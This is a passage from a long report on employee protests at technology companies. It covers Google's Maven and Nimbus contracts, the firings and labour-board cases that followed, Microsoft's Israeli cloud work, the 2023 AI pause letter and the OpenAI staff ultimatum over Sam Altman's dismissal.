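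One of the Google engineers who had opposed Maven told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this is easy to dispute if taken literally, for the reasons just given, but agrees that the overall effect on civilians is unclear. Commanders may use the time they save to strike more often. To take invented numbers, if AI halved civilian deaths per strike from 0.2 to 0.1, but the military carried out 300 strikes instead of 100, total deaths would rise from 20 to 30. The Pentagon has not published the real numbers. Human checks may also become a formality at such speed. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

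The other main argument for taking part is competition with China. Schmidt warned in a New York Times article in February 2020 that the United States could lose its technological lead to China, and he called for much closer partnership between government and industry. He and Work led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in 2021 warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Schmidt held a large stake in Google's parent company, which stood to gain from such partnerships, but his argument could still be right.

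On this view, an American engineer who refuses reduces her own side's share of the world's military AI but not the total. Work wanted AI because he thought Chinese planners had spent a decade studying American weaknesses, which supports the view that China was the real concern behind Maven. But the team first sent its software to Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, for use against opponents with no comparable technology. Manson also doubts that the United States was simply reacting. She points out that American military documents discussed the danger of AI-driven war before Chinese ones did, and she suspects that officials partly built up the fear to justify the programme. A race of this kind can begin because each side prepares for what it thinks the other is doing, and engineers who refuse to join may be among the few people able to slow it.

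Supporters of military AI have a better example in Ukraine than in a hypothetical war over Taiwan. The software helped Ukraine resist an invasion, and the blanket refusal to build "warfare technology" that the staff letter demanded would have withheld that help. The protesters could reply that a supplier cannot choose to help Ukraine but stay out of the next war. The Pentagon, which licenses the system from Palantir, used it in Iran four years later.

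Many defenders of military contracts also say that elected governments, not engineers, should decide how a country defends itself. A few thousand well-paid employees at one company have no mandate from voters, and a public that wants its army to have better software has some reason to resent them. The argument is strongest against staff who try to keep the government from getting a technology at all, which they could do if only their company were able to supply it.

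Google's staff were not in that position. They declined to sell their own labour for a purpose they objected to, and the government remained free to buy the work elsewhere, which it did. Democracies generally let citizens refuse such work, and some let conscripts refuse to fight. Many of the protesters were also not American, so they had no vote in the elections that were supposed to settle the matter. Voters can only decide on what they know about, and few had heard of Maven before Google's staff objected to it. Its budget is still secret.

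## How employers adapted and what the law protects

In 2018, Google's staff could read about Maven on open mailing lists, organise against it on the company's network, and wait for an 18-month contract to run out. Technology companies have since made each of these harder. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that staff protests now succeed less often, partly because employers retaliate more and sign contracts that staff pressure cannot cancel. American labour law also offers limited help to employees who lose their jobs over such protests, because it mostly protects complaints about working conditions and seldom covers objections to an employer's customers.

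### Internal forums and documents

*Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reported that on 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four software engineers who had been active in staff protests. Three of them, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, had helped write a petition, signed by about 1,500 colleagues, asking Google not to work for US Customs and Border Protection. The fourth, Laurence Berland, had criticised management on the company's meme generator. Google said the four had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing material from colleagues' files and calendars.

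Soon afterwards, Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. When Google hired a consulting firm known for anti-union work, Spiers had responded by writing a browser pop-up that reminded colleagues of their right to organise. Google accused her of abusing her access to internal tools (Bond, 2020, *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*).

Google's staff learned about Maven because employees could read about projects other than their own and pass on what they found. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to files, which may contain customers' secrets. But if engineers can be fired for looking through a colleague's documents, fewer people will discover the next contract, and those who do will hesitate to tell anyone. According to CBS News, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies, alleged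 that Google had applied its security policy "selectively", using it only against employees who organised. No judge ruled on the allegation.

Employers also gained more control over the channels employees use to organise. In December 2019 the board decided by three votes to one that employees have no legal right to use their employer's email and other computer systems for organising. The Verge's *Labor board rolls back employee email rights after Google recommendation* (2019) reports that Google was among the companies that had asked for this. Staff can still meet outside work or use their own phones, but they first need to know who else objects, which Google employees learned in 2018 through the company's internal network.

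Google has also tried to restrict what staff discuss. In August 2024 Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, emailed all employees about a government antitrust case, telling them to "refrain from commenting on this case, both internally and externally". The Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge with the labour board, and Google settled in March 2025. In *Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order* (2025), the union said the agreement protected everyone's right to speak about the litigation. The law therefore sets some limit on such orders, but this case took seven months to resolve, and a contract dispute may be over by then.

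### Dismissal and its effect on colleagues

Google had answered the Maven letter mainly with meetings. Unlike meetings, dismissing organisers removes the people who know whom to call and makes speaking out riskier for everyone who remains. Berland told Bloomberg in 2020 that the 2019 dismissals had a chilling effect on colleagues and slowed their organising. He was not a neutral observer, since he was among those dismissed, but many leaders of the earlier protests had left or lost their jobs by then. Google kept working with CBP.

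Dismissing protesters can also draw attention to a dispute. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, said she learned about Google's contract with Israel only in 2024, when the company dismissed American employees for protesting against it. Over the next two years she went from objecting privately to organising colleagues, and she resigned in October 2026, according to HR NEWS, an employment newsletter.

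### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won that contract, the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus, in April 2021. It commits them to supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's government, including its security services and military units, for an initial seven years. Outsiders can seldom tell what a particular unit does with Nimbus because it provides general tools, whereas Maven applied one type of software to one type of footage. In 2024 TIME reported on a draft contract in which Google charged Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for help accessing the cloud, but TIME found no evidence that the military was using Google's cloud for targeting.

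The terms became public in October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian jointly reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to these documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that suspended or restricted use would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes, provided it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

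Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might force the companies to cut off service, or that the companies might do so themselves under pressure from employees or shareholders. One document describes the risk that suppliers would "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Diane Greene had given much the same reason for dropping Maven.

A more unusual clause applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The company must then send Israel a small payment based on the telephone code of that court's country, so an American order (+1) would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels. Google called any suggestion that it had evaded its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and neither company answered questions about whether it had ever made such a payment.

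In December 2020, before Google bid on Nimbus, one of its lawyers warned that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The Intercept (2024) reported that the contract uses "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel's finance ministry refused to release because they were confidential. Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but it has declined to say which of Israel's demands it accepted. The finance ministry said that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies, which fits the leaked documents better than Google's account.

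The difference mattered to staff because Google had used its standard terms to reassure them, including DeepMind's employees in June 2024. That October, employees asked Walker how the company kept its Nimbus work consistent with its AI Principles. The Intercept found that the adjusted terms appeared to contradict what Google had told employees. If the leaked documents are right, Google would have had no right to stop a clear breach of its own rules in Israel, even if it had discovered one.

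A no-withdrawal clause also changes the arithmetic of concession. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a company keeps 20 per cent of a contract as profit and that each departing specialist costs it $1 million. Suppose also that half of Nimbus belongs to Google, since the companies have not published the split. Google's profit over seven years would be $120 million, of which about $69 million would remain in April 2024, with four years to run. If breaking the contract costs a penalty *P*, withdrawing pays only when the number of further departures, *n*, satisfies

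*n* × $1 million > $69 million + *P*

Without a penalty, the threat of about 70 departures would be enough. With a hypothetical penalty of $150 million, it would take about 220. The real penalty is secret, so staff cannot work out how many departures they would need to threaten, and managers can truthfully say that they no longer control the decision.

The clause may not apply after the contract expires. Google let the Maven contract run out and declined to seek another, and staff could press for the same in 2028. But it is unclear whether Google would be free to refuse an extension, and a protest would be hard to sustain for seven years.

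### The April 2024 sit-ins

Staff had opposed Nimbus from the start. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who led the early campaign, announced in August 2022 that she would leave Google after seven years because it had retaliated against her (Botros, 2022). The campaign continued through the group No Tech For Apartheid, whose members said Google had ignored their concerns for three years.

On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for about ten hours, until police detained nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day, and its head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote in a memo to all staff that such behaviour "has no place in our workplace and we will not tolerate it", according to TRT World's *Google fires dozens of employees for protesting its ties with Israel*. Google later confirmed further dismissals without giving a number,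 while the protesters put the total at about 50.

Google said that everyone it dismissed had been "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings". Some of the dismissed employees replied that many of those dismissed had never entered the offices. If they are right, Google punished people for supporting the protest as well as for occupying a room, which would deter a wider group of colleagues. By the assumptions above, replacing 50 specialists would cost $50 million. Google evidently thought the dismissals were worth whatever they cost, and it kept the contract.

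The sit-ins were much smaller than the Maven campaign but much more disruptive. A few dozen people can block an office for a day, but the company can still do its work after firing them. Unlike the air-gap engineers in 2018, the protesters also couldn't withhold anything that Nimbus specifically needed.

### Microsoft and the press

Microsoft faced a similar dispute, but its employees did not persuade it to end the contracts they opposed. In May 2024 they launched a petition demanding, among other things, that Microsoft end its contracts to supply Azure, its cloud platform, to the Israeli government. Some months later the company dismissed two employees who had organised a demonstration at its headquarters. In 2025 an engineer interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech, and Microsoft dismissed another employee who had called its head of AI a "war profiteer".

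+972, Local Call and The Guardian revealed that the Israeli military had stored a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, in breach of the company's terms of service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to the unit involved.

The timing suggests that press coverage was the immediate cause. Staff had been protesting for more than a year, but Microsoft acted soon after reporters published evidence of a specific breach. The evidence also let managers present the decision as enforcing an existing rule, which is easier to defend to other customers than a policy change made because employees demanded it.

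Still, the protests probably contributed. By the time the story broke, employees had made the company's links with Israel a public controversy, so managers could expect any new revelation to bring more disruption at their events. Press reporting and staff action also overlap, because reporters often learn about such contracts from employees. Reporters probably supplied the grounds for Microsoft's decision and staff made them harder to ignore, though no one outside the company can say how much each contributed.

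Microsoft's contracts also left it free to act. Its work for the Israeli military was separate from Nimbus, which Google and Amazon reportedly won over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the no-withdrawal terms. Google also faced protests and damaging press reports, but it had apparently given up its power to respond by accepting those terms. The comparison is weak, though, because reporters had found the military breaking Microsoft's rules and had no equally specific breach to report about Google.

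Microsoft withdrew only some of its services. According to intelligence sources quoted by The Guardian, Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Amazon replaced Microsoft in the same kind of substitution that kept Maven going, and a contract that Amazon could not easily leave made this possible.

### Which actions reach the newspapers

Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, searched an archive of American newspapers, up to 22 March 2025, for reports of political action by Google and Microsoft employees. The search returned 11,859 articles. He and a colleague read 1,201 of them in full, found 154 relevant, and identified 153 separate actions.

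Anonymous leaks to the press and passive internal protest, such as petitions and forum discussions, each made up 22 per cent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 per cent. Before 2015 employees mostly sued or leaked. Petitions, public protests and resignations became common only later. The most frequent cause was pay, benefits and employment status (28 per cent), while war and Palestine together accounted for 14 per cent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, and Google's employees took more of them than Microsoft's.

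The decline since then fits the view that dismissals and tighter rules have worked, but Abdalla points out that newspapers may simply have stopped reporting some protests. His count overlaps by only about 40 per cent with another database of technology workers' actions. Leaks are also overrepresented, since a leak to a reporter is far more likely to be reported than a complaint to a manager. He claims that protests succeed less often than they used to, but his counts can't be used to test this because he recorded what employees did and not whether it worked.

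Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to rate 37 kinds of action. Each question listed four actions, and respondents picked the most and least effective, then the most and least risky. An action's effectiveness score is the share of its appearances in which respondents picked it as most effective minus the share in which they picked it as least effective. If an action appeared in eight questions and a respondent picked it as most effective five times and least effective once, it would score (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

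Respondents generally rated riskier actions as more effective (a rank correlation of 0.58). They rated leaks as moderately risky and among the more effective options, and thought that leaking under one's own name increased both the risk and the effect. Among protests, they rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as the riskiest and most effective. Protests that affected the workplace more received higher ratings on both measures, which suggests that petitions would rank lower. Respondents considered resigning risky but only moderately effective, although they rated resigning in open protest as much more effective than leaving quietly and only slightly riskier. Lawsuits and complaints to regulators were in a group of actions that received some of the lowest ratings for effectiveness.

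These scores reflect the opinions of very few people, only five of whom finished a full set of questions. Their consistent answers show that activists at two companies see the options similarly, but not that they are right. They rated protests like the Nimbus sit-ins among the most effective, yet Google kept the contract. Abdalla presents the scores as a record of activists' perceptions, and they are most useful in helping explain why some staff still prefer leaks or disruption to another petition.

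### What counts as protected protest

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. The main law on protest at work is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Its Section 7 protects employees, whether or not they have a union, when they engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining "or other mutual aid or protection". To claim this protection, an employee must first show that the activity was concerted, meaning that she acted with or for her colleagues. A petition with thousands of signatures easily passes this test, but in May 2026 the National Labor Relations Board upheld Apple's dismissal of a software developer who had sent mass messages about her personal dispute with management, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026).

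An employee must also show that the purpose of her action was mutual aid or protection. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that political advocacy can qualify if it relates to employees' interests as employees. The National Labor Relations Board applied this generously in a 2024 case about a Home Depot worker who refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from his work apron. It held that the message grew out of employees' group complaints about racism in the store, and that an action is protected if improving working conditions is one of its goals, even if it is not the main one.

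Employees can also lose protection by how they protest. Occupying an office risks this, and the law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work but refuse part of it, as the air-gap engineers did. In September 2026, the board's Republican majority narrowed the protection further by abolishing rules that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

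Employees' objections to a product or a customer usually do not qualify for legal protection because of their purpose. If engineers demand that their employer stop selling to an army, they are trying to change what the company sells, which the law treats as management's decision. If they also demand that managers stop punishing colleagues who criticise the contract, that demand concerns their own treatment at work and has a much better claim to protection.

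The labour board's lawyers applied this reasoning to the two employees whom Microsoft dismissed over the headquarters demonstration. In a memorandum of 10 July 2026, the agency's Division of Advice, which guides its regional offices, concluded that Microsoft had acted lawfully. The organisers had linked indirectly to the earlier petition, which included a demand about employees' safety and free speech, but the lawyers found that this did not make working conditions an aim of the protest. They also rejected the argument that ties with Israel could hurt Microsoft's finances and so its employees' pay. National Law Review's *NLRB Division of Advice* reports their view that the law does not protect efforts to influence a product or managerial policy, even if those efforts have some effect on the company's finances.

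The memorandum is the opinion of the agency's lawyers, not a ruling by the board, but it ended the employees' case because the regional office could not bring a complaint. National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a “Workplace” Protest?* reports that the general counsel, Crystal Carey, also wants the board to overturn the Home Depot decision. Overturning it would remove the most helpful precedent for employees who combine a political demand with a workplace one.

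### The Google cases at the labour board

A dismissed employee files a charge with a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board. If the agency's lawyers think the charge has merit, they issue a complaint, which goes to an administrative judge and can then go to the board's five members and a federal court. The general counsel, a presidential appointee, decides which legal theories the lawyers pursue, so whether the agency treats a protest as protected can change with the administration.

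The National Labor Relations Board's position on the engineers Google dismissed in 2019 changed after it got a new general counsel. In December 2020, under a general counsel appointed by Donald Trump, the agency accused Google of illegally dismissing Berland and Spiers. It dropped the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman because its lawyers thought the law didn't protect a protest against work for Customs and Border Protection, according to the engineers' attorney, quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Labor Board Alleges Google Retaliated Against Activists*. In March 2021 Peter Sung Ohr, the acting general counsel under Joe Biden, told regional offices to read the law's phrase "mutual aid or protection" broadly. Two months later he wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law in dismissing the other three, and the agency added them to the complaint in June.

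All five cases ended in settlements, so no judge decided who was right. Fortune (2021) reported that the agency approved Berland's settlement with Google in July 2021. The other four workers settled in March 2022, shortly before their lawyer was due to question Kent Walker. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the workers had to weigh settling against exposing more about Project Vivian, Google's programme for countering staff activism. They did not get their jobs back, and one of them told Vice, "There is no real recourse." Had they won, the board could have ordered Google to reinstate them with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages, which makes the law a weak deterrent to a company of Google's size.

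The Nimbus protesters filed their charge on 29 April 2024, alleging that Google had dismissed or suspended about 50 people for a peaceful protest connected to their working conditions, according to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. They have a better argument than Microsoft's employees on one point, because their livestreamed demands included action on a "health and safety crisis" among staff. Google's claim of physical disruption and Carey's position both weaken their case. More than two years later, nobody had reported an outcome.

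Some employees have even less access to the board. In 2026 the board dropped the case of engineers SpaceX had fired over an open letter criticising Elon Musk, after another agency found that it had jurisdiction over SpaceX, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*. SpaceX had already acquired the AI company xAI by then, so the same reasoning might one day exclude some AI staff. Google's contract workers face a different obstacle. In April 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled an order requiring Google to bargain with a union of YouTube contract workers, because Google had let its contract with their direct employer expire.

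### Discrimination claims in court

Some fired protesters have sued in federal court under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination and retaliation against employees who oppose it. In September 2025 Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in California, allowed former Google employees to pursue a claim that the company fired them for protesting against Nimbus and against the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. She dismissed their state-law claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025).

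In July 2026 a New York judge, Jesse Furman, ruled similarly in the case of Joelle Skaf, an Arab software engineer who had joined the April protest. He let her retaliation and unequal pay claims continue, but noted that Google's arguments about politics and disruption "may ultimately carry the day". He rejected her hostile workplace claim because she had confused "opposition to her political views with opposition to her as an Arab". He also rejected her whistleblower claim because she had not plausibly alleged that she reasonably believed Google was breaking anti-genocide laws, or that she had told the company so, according to JNS's *Judge allows retaliation claims in ex-Google employee’s lawsuit over Israel protest*.

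Both rulings decided only that the claims were strong enough to continue. The plaintiffs must still prove that Google dismissed them for opposing discrimination. A colleague who objected to Nimbus solely because of how an army might use it would have no such claim.

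## AI company staff in 2023, from the pause letter to the OpenAI revolt

Google's staff had objected to what one customer might do with AI, but by 2023 many researchers were more worried about how fast companies were developing it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, called on companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company announced a pause. That November, more than 700 employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, threatened to leave, and within two days they had reversed the board's decision to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.

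### What the pause letter asked

The institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments would impose it if companies could not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

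The letter also asked developers to work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" who could train models more powerful than GPT-4. The institute was not asking companies to withdraw existing products or stop all AI research. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and whose work the letter cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was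 unclear what counted.

The institute later suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which most researchers consider a good proxy for a model's power. A company can estimate how much computation a run will use before starting it, so the rule might have worked. The letter contained no such rule, which made it easier for executives to dismiss.

### Which employees signed

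The institute's sample of prominent signatories includes three employees of a leading AI company, all at Google's DeepMind: research scientists Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, and senior research scientist Zachary Kenton. Krakovna had also co-founded the institute, so her signature is weak evidence of how far the institute's concerns had spread among DeepMind's staff.

Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early list, has 1,341 entries. Besides the three people at DeepMind, four listed Google as their employer, and others listed Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Most of them were software engineers, and few had job titles suggesting that they trained large language models. One was a staff engineer on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and another was head of design for responsible AI at Meta.

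No one on the early list of signatories gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, reported on 30 March that no one from OpenAI had signed, although the Future of Life Institute was still checking new names. An employee of either company could have signed later or left the employer out, as many signatories did. The institute's page showed 31,810 signatures by August 2026. Still, a public group of signatories from either company would have been news.

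The chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, signed the pause letter. The pause would have applied first to their larger rivals, so they had less to lose by supporting it.

The list also included people who had not signed. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top before the letter's official release. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told the site that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also names the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media too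 early and that people had then added names "maliciously".

Aguirre told Carrier Management (2023) that the institute had verified all the top signatories but lacked the capacity to verify the whole list. The three DeepMind names are therefore reliable, but for most of the Google and Microsoft engineers, the only evidence of their employer is what they entered in a form. One name appears twice on the early list, first as a Microsoft employee and then as a former one.

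### What the signatories could withhold

The pause letter and the 2018 letter to Sundar Pichai each had thousands of signatures, but they differed in almost every way that affects bargaining power.

| | Maven letter, 2018 | Pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Nearly 5,000 Google employees | More than 31,000 people, few of them known to work at leading AI companies |
| Whom it addressed | Their own chief executive | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories did not act |
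| What it asked | That Google cancel one contract and never build "warfare technology" | That every laboratory stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| What signatories could withhold | Their work at Google | For most of them, nothing the laboratories needed |
| Partial success | Google gives up the contract but not all military work | One laboratory pauses and the others carry on |

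Neither letter contained a threat, but the 2018 signatories worked for the man they were writing to, so he could expect some of them to refuse tasks or resign, and some did. OpenAI's managers learned from the pause letter that many professors and executives at other companies wanted them to stop. None of these signatories wrote OpenAI's code or ran its computers, so the company could ignore them and keep working. The letter could still influence OpenAI, but only if reporters, voters or officials acted on it.

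Some signatories did have work they could withhold. More than 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March. Like the academics who boycotted KAIST in 2018, they could have refused joint research with companies that kept training larger models, but the letter did not call for this. The three DeepMind signatories could have stopped work, but they all did research on AI safety, so a strike would have slowed research that the letter called for more of.

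A partial success was also worth less in 2023 than in 2018. Suppose three companies each release a more capable model once a year, and one of them pauses for six months. That company falls behind, but the other two keep to their schedules, so the best available model improves about as fast as before. When Google gave up a single contract in 2018, its staff could count that as a result, even though the Pentagon found other suppliers. The institute thought the companies might themselves want a pause but felt "competitive pressure" to continue, so it asked all of them to stop together.

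### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the early signatories what they had hoped to achieve. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. The interviewees approved how the paper represented them.

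Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most respondents did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

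People signed the pause letter because they agreed that AI development was too fast and wanted others to notice. Some hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to inform the public or make it easier for developers to slow down. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he admitted nobody could tell whether they had slowed down because of it.

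The study was a course project without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. It does not identify any respondent as an employee of a leading AI company, so the DeepMind researchers' motives remain unknown. It reports more than 50,000 signatures, well above the 27,565 that the institute counted in May 2023. Even so, the respondents' answers weaken the letter as evidence of support for a pause. If respected researchers signed while rejecting the central request, a company could not tell from the number of signatures how many people would support a pause.

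### What became of the request

The Decoder concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. In May 2023, less than two months after the letter, Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, although the three signatories from its DeepMind laboratory had asked every laboratory to stop such work. In July, Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, who had founded a charity that was among the institute's largest donors, announced his own AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance".

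The letter's requests to governments were somewhat more successful. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a few days later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The letter had asked for oversight of this kind, but officials in both countries were already working on AI policy, and a company that reported a training run could still go ahead with it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

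AI executives were more willing to sign a statement that required nothing of them. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a one-sentence declaration in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Employees of the leading laboratories took longer to make a public request about the pace of development, though Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, shows that many had done so by July 2026.

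### The OpenAI ultimatum

OpenAI's staff acted together in 2023 for a different purpose. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors' duty to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity came before any duty to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave employees no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and several senior researchers resigned that day.

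Over the weekend, investors and executives tried to get Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. OpenAI's largest investor was Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at the company.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700 out of a workforce of about 770. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed, which meant he was calling for his own resignation.

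The board gave way late the next day. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors, including Sutskever, left the board. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since the fourth director stayed and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. This is still the strongest recorded use of employee refusal at an AI company. Nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave, whereas about 5 per cent of Google's staff signed the Maven letter and few of them said that they would leave.

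At the earlier estimate of $1 million to replace a specialist, replacing 700 people would have cost $700 million. That figure understates the board's problem, because no employer could have hired 700 suitable people before customers left and services failed. The directors would have kept the company's name and its expensive models, but almost nobody who knew how to run them.

### Equity, loyalty and the Microsoft offer

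Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign easier to believe. OpenAI's staff could see how many colleagues had signed, so nobody had to fear resigning alone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer promised them jobs at matching pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to use its technology. The Maven protest had been weakened because other companies could take on the work, but this kind of substitution helped OpenAI's staff, who could continue much the same work at Microsoft.

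They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An engineer with equity worth $2 million at that price would keep her salary if she moved to Microsoft, but might lose most of the equity. If Altman came back, she would probably keep both. Employees had another reason to want the company saved, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten the equity of former employees who criticised it.

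Loyalty to Altman and colleagues mattered too. Many employees had helped build the company under him, and hundreds posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. The board's silence strengthened his position, since staff who knew no reason for the dismissal had little cause to defend it. Some employees later told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign and that few people wanted to work at Microsoft.

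These motives all favoured signing, so they can't be separated. Equity explains the near-unanimity best, since it gave even people who cared little for Altman a reason to want him back. It explains Sutskever's signature less well, since he said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and had never intended to harm the company. Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left, because the board conceded before anyone had to.

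### Whether safety was at issue

Early commentary often described the dismissal as a fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to sell it. Some facts fit this description. Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, and Shear had said that September that he favoured slowing AI development sharply. But Shear wrote shortly after his appointment that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

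A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. These findings call for some caution because the new board owed its position to the staff's victory and published only a summary of the review.

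Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had come to believe they could not trust what he told them. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against one another. Altman's defenders dispute this picture of him.

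Toner's account and the law firm's can largely both be true. The directors could have dismissed Altman without objecting to any particular product and still thought safety was at stake, because they could not supervise a company whose chief executive misled them. On this view, the board was itself a means of restraining AI, and employees overruled it. If Toner is wrong about Altman, employees corrected a hasty decision that the board had failed to explain. Either way, OpenAI's staff used refusal to get what they wanted in November 2023, which was to keep their company and its leader.

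### Links to Maven

At least one prominent signatory of the pause letter, Peter Asaro, had helped to write the academics' 2018 letter in support of Google's protesting staff. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had also published the open letter on autonomous weapons that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed, and it has campaigned for a treaty on such weapons. Both links come from the campaign against autonomous weapons rather than from Google's employees. The pause letter, the institute's answers to questions about it, and Struckman and Kupiec's study do not mention Maven.

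The institute named a different precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which scientists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists had halted some of that work before the conference, which they could do because the experiments were their own. Most people who signed the pause letter had no training runs to stop.

No such link is known for the OpenAI ultimatum. The letter did not mention Maven, and none of the known Maven organisers took part. Like Google's employees, OpenAI's had scarce skills and could find work elsewhere, but that is not evidence that they had learned from Google's. Nadella's announcement, which came only hours before their letter, was a more immediate prompt.

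## Disclosure and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

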